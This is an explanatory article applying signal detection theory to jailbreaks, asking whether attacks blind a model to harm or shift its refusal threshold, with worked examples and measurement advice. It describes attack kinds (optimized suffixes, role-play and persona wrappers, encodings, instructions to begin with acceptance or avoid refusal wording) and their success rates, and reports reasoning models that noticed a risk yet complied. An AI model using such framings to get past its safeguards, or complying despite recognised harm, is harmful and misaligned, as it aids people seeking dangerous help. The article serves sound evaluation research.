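# Do jailbreaks blind language models to harm or shift their refusal threshold?

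## Refusals, jailbreaks and signal detection theory

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model answer a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests for help with crime, violence or abuse, and users began sharing ways around that training soon after ChatGPT came out. Researchers have since described many kinds of attack, but it is harder to establish what changes inside a model when an attack works.

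A user asks a model which tools would cut down a stop sign, a request that *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) used as a stand-in for more harmful ones. The model refuses. The user then asks the same question as part of a piece of fiction, and the model answers. Two explanations fit this transcript. The fiction may have blinded the model to the harm, so that its internal computation no longer separated the request from a harmless question about road signs. Or the model may still have separated the two but required more evidence of harm before refusing.

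Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can check whether a model identified a risk before it complied. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,000 prompts from a public safety dataset and used a second model to check the written reasoning for this. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analyzed, the model had identified a risk in its reasoning and answered anyway. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%. This evidence is suggestive, but written reasoning is itself output and may not match the computation that determines the answer, and many chat models don't write any.

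### How models refuse and how attackers get around it

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a large body of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse certain categories of request, usually with human preference ratings or feedback from another model. Through this training, the words that open a refusal become the most likely continuation of some inputs. Developers don't program in a numerical cut-off. When researchers refer to a model's refusal threshold, they are using a theory to describe its behavior, much as psychologists do with people.

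Attacks on this training come in a few main kinds. An optimized suffix is a string, often gibberish to a human reader, that an automated search finds and the attacker adds to the end of the request. A persona or role-play attack surrounds the request with a character, a scenario and instructions about how to respond. Persuasive rewriting rewords the request and adds an argument for helping. Encoding attacks put the request into a cipher, a text encoding or program code. Attackers also combine these. Wei and colleagues tested attacks on 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their own testing. The strongest combination got on-topic answers from GPT-4 to 94% of the requests, compared with 3% without an attack. For every request, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude v1.3. Those models date from 2023, but the same kinds of attack are still used.

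Whether a jailbreak blinds a model to harm depends partly on what it does to the text of the request. An encoding removes the familiar words, while a role-play attack usually keeps them and adds a wrapper, which is text that surrounds the request and leaves it readable. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, chose role-play partly because it leaves the request readable. They paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same grammatical form, then put both in identical wrappers so that only the request differed between the two prompts.

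Comparisons of that kind can use the model's hidden states as well as its answers. A model represents each token as a hidden state, a vector of often thousands of numbers, which is updated by a series of layers. Within a layer, attention combines information from different token positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The hidden state at a late token can therefore carry information about all the tokens before it.

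Researchers can use simple classifiers and directions in the space of hidden states to look for traces of harmfulness and refusal at two places in the prompt. They can look for harmfulness at the end of the user's request, where the model has just read the whole request. A few fixed tokens then mark the start of the assistant's turn. Researchers can look for refusal at the last of these tokens, from which the model produces the first word of its answer.

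### The theory and its origin

The terms for distinguishing blindness from a shifted threshold come from radar and the study of perception. The Association for Psychological Science, in *John Swets*, credits Swets, a psychologist, with borrowing the idea from Second World War radar experts and adapting it to human decisions. Acoustics Today (2021) places the development of signal detection theory in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal signal detectors and Spike Tanner applied their results to the senses. The theory builds on Gustav Fechner's 1860 proposal that a sensation is a noisy measurement, so people who lift two nearly equal weights will sometimes feel the lighter one as heavier, even when they aren't guessing.

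Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* uses the example of someone on a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps. The theory assumes that all the clues (the sound, a faint outline, a trace of perfume) combine into a single number, the strength of the evidence that somebody is there. That number is higher on average when somebody is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next. Over many occasions, its values form two overlapping bell curves, one for when nobody is there and one for when somebody is. The observer sets a threshold and says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Because the curves overlap, no threshold avoids every error.

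Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, carry this over to refusal. A harmful request is the signal, and a refusal is the "yes" response. Four outcomes follow:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless request | False alarm (over-refusal) | Correct rejection |

The last label is confusing, since a "correct rejection" is a harmless request that the model answers. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Both depend on what counts as a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth count only explicit refusals, so they put a clarifying question in the right-hand column. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also counts indirect refusals.

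### Sensitivity and criterion

Two numbers describe the model in this picture. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Put zero at that midpoint and give both curves a standard deviation of one. The harmless curve then peaks at −d'/2 and the harmful curve at +d'/2, and the model refuses whatever lies above c. So

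H = Φ(d'/2 − c)  and  F = Φ(−d'/2 − c),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Let z be the inverse of Φ, which turns a share back into a position on the axis. Then z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other gives d', and adding them gives −2c:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A lower c means more refusals of both kinds of request. If either rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite. The usual repair is to add half a case to the count of refusals and one case to the total before dividing. (Some texts, Landy's chapter among them, measure the criterion from the peak of the noise curve instead of the midpoint, which adds d'/2 to it. The two versions can move differently when d' itself changes.)

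Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses a memory test to show why both numbers are necessary. One person correctly calls 84% of previously seen faces "old" and wrongly calls 16% of new faces "old". For another person, the rates are 98% and 50%. Both have a d' of about 2, so they distinguish old faces from new ones about equally well, but the second person says "old" more readily, with c at about −1 instead of 0. Accuracy averaged over the two kinds of face is 84% for the first person and 74% for the second, which could be mistaken for a difference in memory. Likewise, a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones is not necessarily better at telling them apart than a model that refuses 84% and 16%.

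Computing d' or c requires harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Wixted calls testing items from only one state of the world a surprisingly common mistake, and researchers make it when they report only a jailbreak's success rate. In the 2023 experiments, Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request under the role-play attacks, but Wei and colleagues noticed that it also refused a harmless control prompt in the same wrappers. One control prompt is too few to estimate F, but the result looks more like a general tendency to refuse role-play than accurate detection of harm.

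### The ROC curve and its area

Keep d' fixed and slide the threshold from strict to lax, and H and F rise and fall together. The line they trace, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical, is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve:

H = Φ(z(F) + d').

As d' increases, the curve bends toward the top left corner, where a model would refuse every harmful request and no harmless ones. When d' = 0, the curve is the diagonal H = F.

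The area under the curve, AUROC, has a handy meaning: it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher on the evidence scale than a randomly chosen harmless one. When the two curves have equal variances, that chance follows directly from d'. The difference between the two scores has mean d' and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, and the probability that it exceeds zero is

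AUROC = Φ(d'/√2).

A d' of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. A d' of 1 gives about 0.76, and a d' of 2 about 0.92. AUROC is also useful when bell curves describe the data poorly, because it can be calculated for any score that ranks requests, whatever the shape of the score's distribution. Studies of hidden states often report it for this reason. A d' calculated from a single pair of rates depends more on the theory's assumptions. If the evidence varies more among harmful requests than among harmless ones, moving the threshold alone will change the calculated d'.

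Signal detection theory was built for radar operators and human listeners, so whether it suits language models needs testing. It predicts that a change in the odds or the incentives will move the criterion, c, and leave sensitivity, d', roughly where it was. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written after the prompt had stated what share of them were. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always toward answering "AI", while sensitivity stayed approximately constant. In the other 24, the model gave almost every text the same answer at either share, so a change in the criterion would not have shown. For refusals, Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation) moved c more, and more consistently, than d'. They also caution that a d' calculated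 from refusals does not directly measure whether a model recognizes harm, because a model could clearly distinguish harmful requests internally and still show a low d' if that distinction only weakly affected its behavior.

### Two hypotheses from 2023

Before researchers had measurements of this kind, Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and researchers still frame much of the discussion in those terms.

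They called one hypothesis "competing objectives." Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and an attack can make these goals conflict. GPT-4 answered 22% of the harmful requests when a prompt told it to begin with an enthusiastic acceptance, but 6% when the required opening was a plain greeting. It answered 25% when given a list of rules that excluded the usual wording of refusals, and none when those rules were reversed. These instructions don't disguise the request, so the hypothesis fits a threshold shift better, in which the evidence of harm is intact but something else outweighs it.

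Signal detection theory has a natural place for that "something else". An ideal observer sets the threshold by the odds of a signal and the costs of each error. In the notation above, the best criterion is

c* = (1/d') × ln[(P(harmless) / P(harmful)) × (V₀ / V₁)],

where V₀ is what the observer gains by answering a harmless request instead of refusing it, and V₁ is what it gains by refusing a harmful one instead of answering it. An airport screener for whom a missed bomb is catastrophic should stop bags on slight evidence, though the rarity of bombs pulls the other way. An attack that makes refusal costlier, by setting it against an explicit instruction, would act like a larger V₀ and raise the threshold. This is an analogy, since nobody has shown that a chat model computes such a sum.

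The other hypothesis is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to follow requests in forms where it never learned to refuse. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests when they were written in a common text encoding. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the input, so GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable. This hypothesis suggests blindness more than a threshold shift, because the unfamiliar form may keep the model from recognizing the harm.

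Neither case points conclusively to blindness or to a shifted threshold. A model that decodes a request well enough to answer it must represent the content internally, and it may also represent the request's harmfulness without linking it to refusal. Conversely, a fictional frame can change what a request means and so reduce the evidence of harm itself. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the hidden states of the closed models they studied, and they acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect.

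### Why the answer matters

If an attack has only raised the threshold, the model is still on its old ROC curve. A developer can restore the old hit rate and over-refusal rate by lowering the threshold for requests of that kind. If the attack has reduced d', the model has dropped to a lower curve, and no threshold will restore both rates. A developer can still make the model refuse more harmful requests, but it will also refuse more harmless ones. In the extreme case of d' = 0, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests also refuses 90% of harmless ones. Improving this tradeoff requires better evidence of harm, which a developer can get by training the model to recognize harm in the form the attack uses or by adding a separate filter that can.

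## What blindness and a threshold shift each predict

In a hypothetical model, the evidence of harm averages 0 across harmless requests and 2.5 across harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The model refuses whenever the evidence exceeds 1, so it refuses 93.3% of harmful requests and 15.9% of harmless ones. An attack then cuts the refusal rate for harmful requests to 30.9%. At least four changes inside the model could produce that drop.

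In case A, the attack blinds the model. The only change is that average evidence for harmful requests falls from 2.5 to 0.5, so these requests look much like harmless ones. An unfamiliar encoding might do this.

In case B, the evidence is unchanged, but the model now refuses only when the evidence exceeds 3. A strict instruction never to refuse might have this effect.

In case C, the attack makes both kinds of request seem less harmful. It lowers their averages by 2, to −2 and 0.5, while the threshold stays at 1. A fictional setting, for example, might make whatever happens inside it seem less serious.

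In case D, the model recognizes the harm with the full separation of 2.5 as it reads the request, but a separation of only 0.5 reaches the computation that determines the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues measured something similar in successful role-play attacks. The contrast between harmful and benign requests kept 75% to 80% of its usual strength at the request, but only 9% to 14% where the answer begins.

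| | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | Threshold | H | F | d' | c | −z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 93.3% | 15.9% | 2.5 | −0.25 | 1 |
| A: blindness | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| B: raised threshold | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 30.9% | 0.13% | 2.5 | 1.75 | 3 |
| C: common shift | −2 | 0.5 | 1 | 30.9% | 0.13% | 2.5 | 1.75 | 3 |
| D: weakened link | 0 | 2.5 at the request, 0.5 at the decision | 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

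### What refusals can separate

A tester who tried the attack only on harmful requests would record a success rate of 69.1% in every case. Putting harmless requests through the same attack would separate two of the cases from the other two. Out of 1,000 harmless requests, the model would refuse about 159 under blindness or a weakened link (cases A and D), and one or two under a raised threshold or a common shift (cases B and C). With these numbers, even 100 requests would usually be enough, since the model would refuse about 16 in A and D and would have an 87% chance of refusing none in B and C.

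Vision scientists long left out the equivalent control. In studies of inattentional blindness, people who are busy with another task often deny noticing an object in plain view, and many researchers took this to mean that they hadn't seen it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) added trials with no extra object, to measure the false-alarm rate, and follow-up questions about the object. Among people who denied noticing a red line, 63.6% correctly picked the side it had appeared on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so as a group they still had some sensitivity to it.

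Harmless requests still leave B tied with C, and A tied with D. The tie between B and C follows from the algebra. Write μ₀ for the harmless mean, μ₁ for the harmful mean and t for the threshold, and keep the standard deviations at 1. Then

z(H) = μ₁ − t  and  z(F) = μ₀ − t.

We can estimate only these two differences from refusals. Lowering both means by 2 has the same effect on both differences as raising the threshold by 2, so collecting more refusals would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't show which change had occurred.

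A and D tie because, as Gupta and Tanwisuth explained, refusals reflect only the evidence that affects the decision. Signal detection theory places all the evidence on a single scale, but in a language model the separation between harmful and harmless requests can differ across layers and token positions.

### Why c can move when the threshold does not

In case A, c rises from −0.25 to 0.75 even though the threshold stays at 1. Interpreting c as the model's reluctance to refuse would lead someone to conclude wrongly that the attack had raised the threshold, when it had only hidden the harm.

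The trouble is that the midpoint from which c is measured has moved. It was at 1.25 before the attack, a little above the threshold, and at 0.25 afterwards, well below it. Substituting the expressions for z(H) and z(F) into the formula for c gives

c = t − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2.

If the harmful mean falls by 2 and nothing else changes, c rises by 1. Raising the threshold itself by 1 has the same effect on c. The change in c alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases, but d' does, because it falls by 2 in the first and doesn't change in the second.

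A better measure for this purpose is the criterion measured from the harmless mean, −z(F), which equals t − μ₀. In the worked example, it stays at 1 under blindness and rises to 3 when the threshold rises. However, it isolates a threshold shift only if the harmless distribution doesn't move. In case C it also rises to 3, because the harmless mean drops by 2 while the threshold stays fixed.

The inattentional blindness experiments show that c is easy to misread. In the fifth experiment, 71% of people who were shown an unexpected object reported it, as did 7.3% of those who were shown nothing, which gives a c of 0.45. Nartker and colleagues describe this as a conservative bias, which is correct in that the threshold lies above the midpoint, but it doesn't show that inattention made people more cautious. The threshold, −z(F), was 1.45. If the object had been more conspicuous, with a d' of 2.9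 instead of about 2, the same threshold would have given a c of zero.

### When a bias is a change in perception

In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) argued against the common practice in psychology of treating d' as the measure of perception and c as the measure of decisions. They agreed that a change in decision strategy will move c, but argued that c can also change when the strategy stays the same.

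Their example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. They simulated observers who saw lines of 5 cm and 7 cm and called a line "long" if it appeared longer than 6 cm. Perceived length varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the tails lengthened or shortened it by 13%. The illusion changed c but not d', even though the simulated observers never changed their rule.

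Suppose the tails shift the apparent length of both lines by 0.8 cm, which is about 13% of 6 cm. With outward tails, the two lines look 5.8 cm and 7.8 cm long on average, and the observer calls 43% of the short lines and 93% of the long ones "long". With inward tails, the observer calls 7% of the short lines and 57% of the long ones "long". d' is 1.67 in both conditions, while c goes from −0.67 to 0.67. An observer who sees the lines at their true lengths on average, but moves the cut-off to 5.2 cm for outward tails and 6.8 cm for inward ones, would produce the same four percentages. Witt and colleagues also got similar values of d' and c when they reran their simulation with a response bias in place of the illusion.

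This has led researchers astray. When two objects move through each other on a screen, a sound at the moment they meet makes people more likely to report that they bounced. Grove and colleagues found in 2012 that the sound changed c but not d', and concluded that it affected decisions. Witt and colleagues replied that a sound that made every collision look more like a bounce would have produced the same result.

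They allow one exception, when a manipulation can shift only the signal distribution because the other trials contain nothing to perceive. A perceptual bias will then appear in d', and they hold that c can be read as a measure of decision. Case A shows that this reading fails when c is measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, because the midpoint moves even if only the harmful distribution does. The exception does work for −z(F), but refusal tests seldom meet its condition. They resemble judging short lines against long ones more than detecting a faint sound in silence, because a harmless request also has a topic, a tone and some apparent degree of danger, and an attack that surrounds it with a story can change how dangerous it looks.

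For a language model, a rise in c with a steady d' could mean that the refusal threshold has risen or that every request looks less harmful. Gupta and Tanwisuth found an average c of 0.30 under system prompts that told models to refuse unsafe requests and 0.55 under prompts that told them to answer directly, with c lower under the refusal prompts for all 13 models. They describe this as a difference in willingness to refuse, which may well be right, but a prompt that mentions danger could also produce the same refusals by making every request look more dangerous.

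Nobody programmed a cut-off into the model, so "raising the threshold" has to mean that some computation after the recognition of harm weakens the case for refusing every request by the same amount. In a common shift, the recognition itself changes. The difference matters if a developer installs a filter that reads the model's own evidence of harm and blocks any request that scores above 1. The filter would catch 93.3% of the harmful requests under a raised threshold, as it did before the attack, but only 30.9% under a common shift, which is no more than the model refuses anyway.

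Choices alone can't separate a sensory change from a shift in the decision threshold, so psychologists have to measure something else as well. Witthoft, Sha and colleagues (2018) did this for faces in *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation*. After looking at a happy face, people judge a neutral one to be sad, which researchers usually attribute to a sensory change. The study recorded choices and response times from six volunteers, over roughly 6,000 trials each, and fitted a model in which an observer gathers evidence until there is enough for one answer. A purely sensory change should have shifted choices and response times together. Instead, responses became faster overall, and more so for the expression opposite to the one people had been looking at, which implied that they also needed less evidence to give that answer. The adaptation changed both perception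 and decision-making, and there is no reason to expect a jailbreak to change only one of them. With language models, researchers can examine hidden states, which is a more direct check than response times.

### Decision noise

So far the threshold has been a fixed number. If it wobbles from one occasion to the next, or if chance enters anywhere else between the evidence and the response, the result is decision noise, and refusal counts mix it up with the overlap between harmful and harmless requests. Suppose the threshold varies around its average t with standard deviation s. The measured values then shrink to

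d'/√(1 + s²)  and  (t − μ₀)/√(1 + s²),

where the expression on the right is what −z(F) now estimates.

With no attack and s = 1, the model from the worked example refuses 85.6% of harmful requests and 24.0% of harmless ones. Measured d' drops from 2.5 to 1.77, though the model recognizes harm as well as before, and −z(F) drops from 1 to 0.71, though the average threshold hasn't moved. If an attack raised the average threshold to 3 and added the same noise, measured d' would again be 1.77 and −z(F) would be 2.12, which would look like partial blindness with a modest threshold shift. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* demonstrates the same bias for models of human observers, whose estimated sensitivity falls as their criterion fluctuates more.

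One source of such noise in language models is that they usually pick each token partly at random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, repeating each prompt with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. At a temperature of 1, the responses to between 12% and 24% of the prompts varied across seeds between refusal, a partial answer and a full one. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, 5% to 12% still did. Some of the changes at temperature 0 came from small differences in the hardware's arithmetic, and some came from the language model that graded the answers. For one of the tested models, the grader caused at least 9 of the 81 changes.

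The instability was concentrated in certain topics. All 15 requests about self-harm got the same verdict in at least four out of five samples, but 89% of the requests about copyrighted text did not. Decision noise would produce this kind of pattern, since small random variation changes the verdict only on requests whose evidence lies near the threshold. The pattern isn't proof of decision noise, because Larsen sorted the requests into topics by keyword, and d' can't be calculated without harmless requests.

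Decision noise is in one respect easier to study in models than in people, because a person who sees the same picture twice may perceive it differently as well as decide differently. If a researcher runs the same prompt through a model twice, the hidden states at the end of the prompt are the same apart from rounding, whatever the seed. Almost all the variation arises afterwards, so repeating each prompt gives a fairly direct estimate of decision noise. This estimate is harder to interpret for reasoning models, because the reasoning steps they sample become part of the evidence.

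Lowering the temperature reduces the noise, but it also changes both what the model writes and how confident it is in its answer. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature only shifts the criterion when models answer factual questions, using the probability a model assigned to its answer as the evidence that the answer was right. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion, but it also raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15, even as the answers got worse. In one model, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. These results concern factual questions, not refusals, but they are a good reason to keep the temperature the same with and without the attack.

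### Telling the cases apart

To tell the cases apart, a researcher could use refusals and the harm signal (a reading of harmfulness taken from the model's hidden states at the end of the request) as follows.

1. Put harmful requests and matched harmless ones to the model, with and without the attack, several times each at the same temperature. If many prompts get different verdicts on different runs, estimate the decision noise before interpreting d' or −z(F).
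2. Compare refusals of harmless requests. If they hold steady while refusals of harmful requests fall, the attack has blinded the model (A) or weakened the link to its decision (D). If both fall and d' holds, it has raised the threshold (B) or made everything look tamer (C).
3. To separate A from D, check whether the harm signal still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones under the attack. In the worked example its AUROC would be about 0.64 for a blinded model and 0.96 for one with a weakened link.
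4. To separate B from C, compare the average harm signal with and without the attack. Under a raised threshold neither average moves. Under a common shift both fall.

AUROC can't be used to compare the averages, because it depends only on ranking and would be 0.96 in both B and C. The researcher also has to keep all scores on one scale, because retraining the probe on attacked prompts, or centering each condition on its own mean, would erase the shift being measured. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used a suitable design, with harmful and benign goals in plain and wrapped versions and a single frozen score between 0 and 1. Its reported effects imply that wrapping lowered the average score by about 0.22 for harmful requests and hardly changed it for benign ones, which is closer to blindness than to a common shift.

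Sorting requests by outcome before comparing them can also mislead. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* shows that when researchers divide human observers' trials by response, the average internal signal in each group depends on where the threshold lies. In the worked example without an attack, the harmful requests that the model answers have average evidence of 0.56, and those it refuses average 2.64. When the attack raises the threshold to 3, the averages become 1.99 and 3.64, although the evidence for each request is unchanged. The answered requests still average lower than the refused ones, which could be mistaken for a sign that the attack hid the harm. The average over all harmful requests is 2.5 both with and without the attack, which correctly indicates that the attack did not hide the harm.

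Real attacks may not fit any one case. *HARC* (2026) reports one attack that lowered the internal signal for refusal, another that lowered the signal for harmfulness, and a third that lowered both. Even if a harm signal remains after an attack, the model may not normally rely on it to refuse, since a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. To show that the model does rely on it, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes too.

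## Measuring the change from refusals

Anyone who can prompt a model can count its refusals, so refusals are usually the first evidence available about a jailbreak. To interpret the counts, researchers need harmful and harmless requests, the same jailbreak wrapper around both, and a reliable way to label the answers. A mistake in any of these can make a raised refusal threshold look like blindness to harm, or hide a real loss of sensitivity.

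### Choosing the requests

Each harmful request should have a harmless partner on the same topic and in the same grammatical form, like the pairs Chowdhury and colleagues built. If the harmful requests were mostly about chemistry and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, a wrapper that made the model more likely to refuse chemistry requests would raise H more than F. This would raise d' even though the model had become no better at recognizing harm.

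This measurement also requires requests that are actually harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) inspected 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. The models tested in that comparison had answered between 31% and 52% of the prompts without any attack. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activity, the researchers judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's usage policy, seven were borderline and two were fine.

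Mislabeled requests bias the measured change in d'. In the worked example from the previous section, the model refuses 93.3% of harmful requests and 15.9% of harmless ones, for a d' of 2.5. If a fifth of the supposedly harmful requests are really harmless, the measured H is 0.8 × 93.3% + 0.2 × 15.9% = 77.8%, and the measured d' falls to 1.77. If an attack then raises the threshold from 1 to 3 and changes nothing else, the measured d' rises to 2.32, so the attack seems to have improved the model's detection of harm.

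Harmless requests cause trouble when they are too easy. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model that has just refused a large request becomes more willing to grant a smaller one. To find suitable requests, Jordan first sent 7,664 prompts from ten public datasets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their refusal rates depended heavily on the dataset:

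| Dataset | Kind of request | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Harmless | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | Harmless | 15.2% | 45.2% |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful | 80.8% | 97.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 59.7% | 98.4% |

XSTest dates from 2023 and consists of safe questions that sound dangerous. Current models refuse so few of them that F has almost no room to fall. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and one of XSTest's 250 safe questions, its d' is 4.16 with the usual correction for extreme rates. If an attack then raises the threshold by one standard deviation, the model refuses 74% of harmful requests and about 0.02% of safe questions, which in a set of 250 almost always means none. The correction turns zero refusals into a rate of 0.2%, and d' falls to 3.52, so a pure threshold shift looks like partial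 blindness. If the model had initially refused 30% of the safe questions, the same attack would have cut those refusals from 75 to about 16, which is easy to measure.

But harder requests change the values of d' and c themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 91.6% of the HarmBench requests in Jordan's screen. Pairing that rate with its refusals on XSTest gives a d' of 3.88 and a c of 0.57, while pairing it with its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard gives 2.23 and −0.25. The model and its threshold are the same, but the first c indicates a bias against refusing and the second a bias toward refusing. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about tests of when a model should act, for example by calling a tool. A criterion calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on each benchmark's mix of examples, so researchers can't compare it across benchmarks. They can still compare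 c on the same requests with and without an attack.

Some of a model's refusals in a trial run are partly chance. If a researcher keeps only the harmful requests that the model refused, since only those call for a jailbreak, the model would still answer a few of them without any attack when asked again. As an example of how far rates can drift after selection, requests in Jordan's data that were chosen because models sometimes refused and sometimes answered them had an answer rate of 42.3% in the selection runs and 23.1% in a fresh run. After filtering, the researcher has to run the plain requests again and use the new rates as the baseline.

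### Wrapping both requests

The wrapper should match character for character around both members of a pair. Even then, it can change refusals by adding text. As a control, *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* placed a neutral passage, repeated 37 times, before each request. Gemma-3-12B refused 4.5% of harmless requests without this filler and 29.6% with it. Jordan's main experiment used 60 questions asking for a negative opinion about real institutions. Answering a harmless factual question first made all nine tested models less likely to comply, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. To attribute an effect to a persona or story, a tester therefore needs a third condition with neutral text of the same length.

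Encoding attacks require a check that the model can read the encoding. A model that can't decode a request may produce nonsense, and simply counting refusals would misclassify that nonsense as an answer. If the model gives a sensible answer to the encoded harmless partner of the request, it can read the encoding, at least for text of that kind.

### Labeling the answers

The quickest way to find refusals is to search for stock phrases at the start of the answer. Jordan found that this method overcounted refusals for GPT-5 mini, giving a rate of 32.8% compared with 20.9% from two language models acting as judges, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers. It undercounted them for Claude Opus 5, giving 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%, because Opus 5 words its refusals conversationally.

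Judges need a rule for partial refusals, in which a model declines one part of a request and helps with another. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict their own refusals and scored the predictions twice, counting partial refusals first as refusals and then as answers. The choice changed accuracy by 15 to 32 points for the Claude and GPT models, but by only 0.3 points for Llama 3.1 405B, which tends to refuse outright or not at all. A wrapper that turned flat refusals into partial ones would lower H only if partial refusals counted as answers, so both scores are worth reporting.

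The judge's errors matter most when they differ between the plain and wrapped conditions. If a judge recognizes a share a of true refusals and mislabels a share b of answers as refusals, then

measured rate = a × true rate + b × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues use the equivalent formula for attack success. In their example, an attack succeeds half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The expected measured success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system. The researchers also warn that gibberish suffixes may produce confused answers that a judge wrongly counts as successes.

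Suppose a role-play wrapper leads the model to refuse in character, and the judge misses a fifth of those refusals but makes no other errors. In the worked example, H would appear to fall from 93.3% to 74.7%, and F from 15.9% to 12.7%. The measured d' would drop from 2.5 to 1.80 and c would rise from −0.25 to 0.24, even though the model's true refusal rates had not changed. Researchers can guard against this by hand-labeling a sample of responses from each condition without knowing which condition each response came from.

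With commercial models, a separate safety classifier may stop a request before the model finishes an answer. In Jordan's screen, such a classifier blocked 794 of the prompts sent to Opus 5, while the model wrote 790 refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier accounted for almost three quarters of the apparent over-refusal. Counting blocks and refusals together measures the whole product, so a researcher has to separate them to measure the model's own threshold. Discarding the blocked requests separately in each condition can bias the comparison, because a jailbreak wrapper may get the most alarming requests past the classifier, and the model would then face a harder set with the attack than without it. Comparing only the requests that the classifier let through in both conditions avoids this problem.

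### From counts to d' and c

Before calculating d' and c, the researcher applies the log-linear correction to the harmful and harmless counts in every condition, adding half a case to the refusals and one to the total. This keeps z finite but adds no information to the sample. When a model refuses every harmful request, z(H) depends only on the number of requests. It is 1.59 for 8 requests, 2.58 for 100 and 3.17 for 655. Differences in d' between such models could therefore come entirely from the sizes of the test sets.

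A bootstrap then estimates the uncertainty. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the requests, with replacement, keeping each request's plain and wrapped answers together, and recalculates the change in d' and c. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the requests are in matched pairs, each pair should also stay together. The method fails when the observed refusal rate is 0% or 100%. For example, if the model refused all 8 harmful requests, every new sample will also contain 8 refusals, and the uncertainty in H will seem to be zero, even though a model with a true refusal rate of 69% would refuse all 8 about one time in twenty.

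The precision of d' and c depends on the number of requests. With n requests, the standard error of z(H) is approximately √(H(1 − H)/n) divided by the height of the standard bell curve at z(H), and the same formula applies to F. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the 95% interval in the worked example is about ±0.48 for d' and ±0.24 for c. The interval for c is half as wide because c is half of a sum, while d' is a difference that isn't halved. Ten times as many requests would narrow both intervals by a factor of about three.

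Repeating the same requests is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Jordan measured how much a preceding refusal changed Opus 5's compliance. With 60 requests, going from one attempt at each to ten narrowed the interval for that change from ±12.9 points to ±8.6. Increasing the number of requests from 10 to 60, with ten attempts at each, narrowed it from ±19.4 points to ±8.7.

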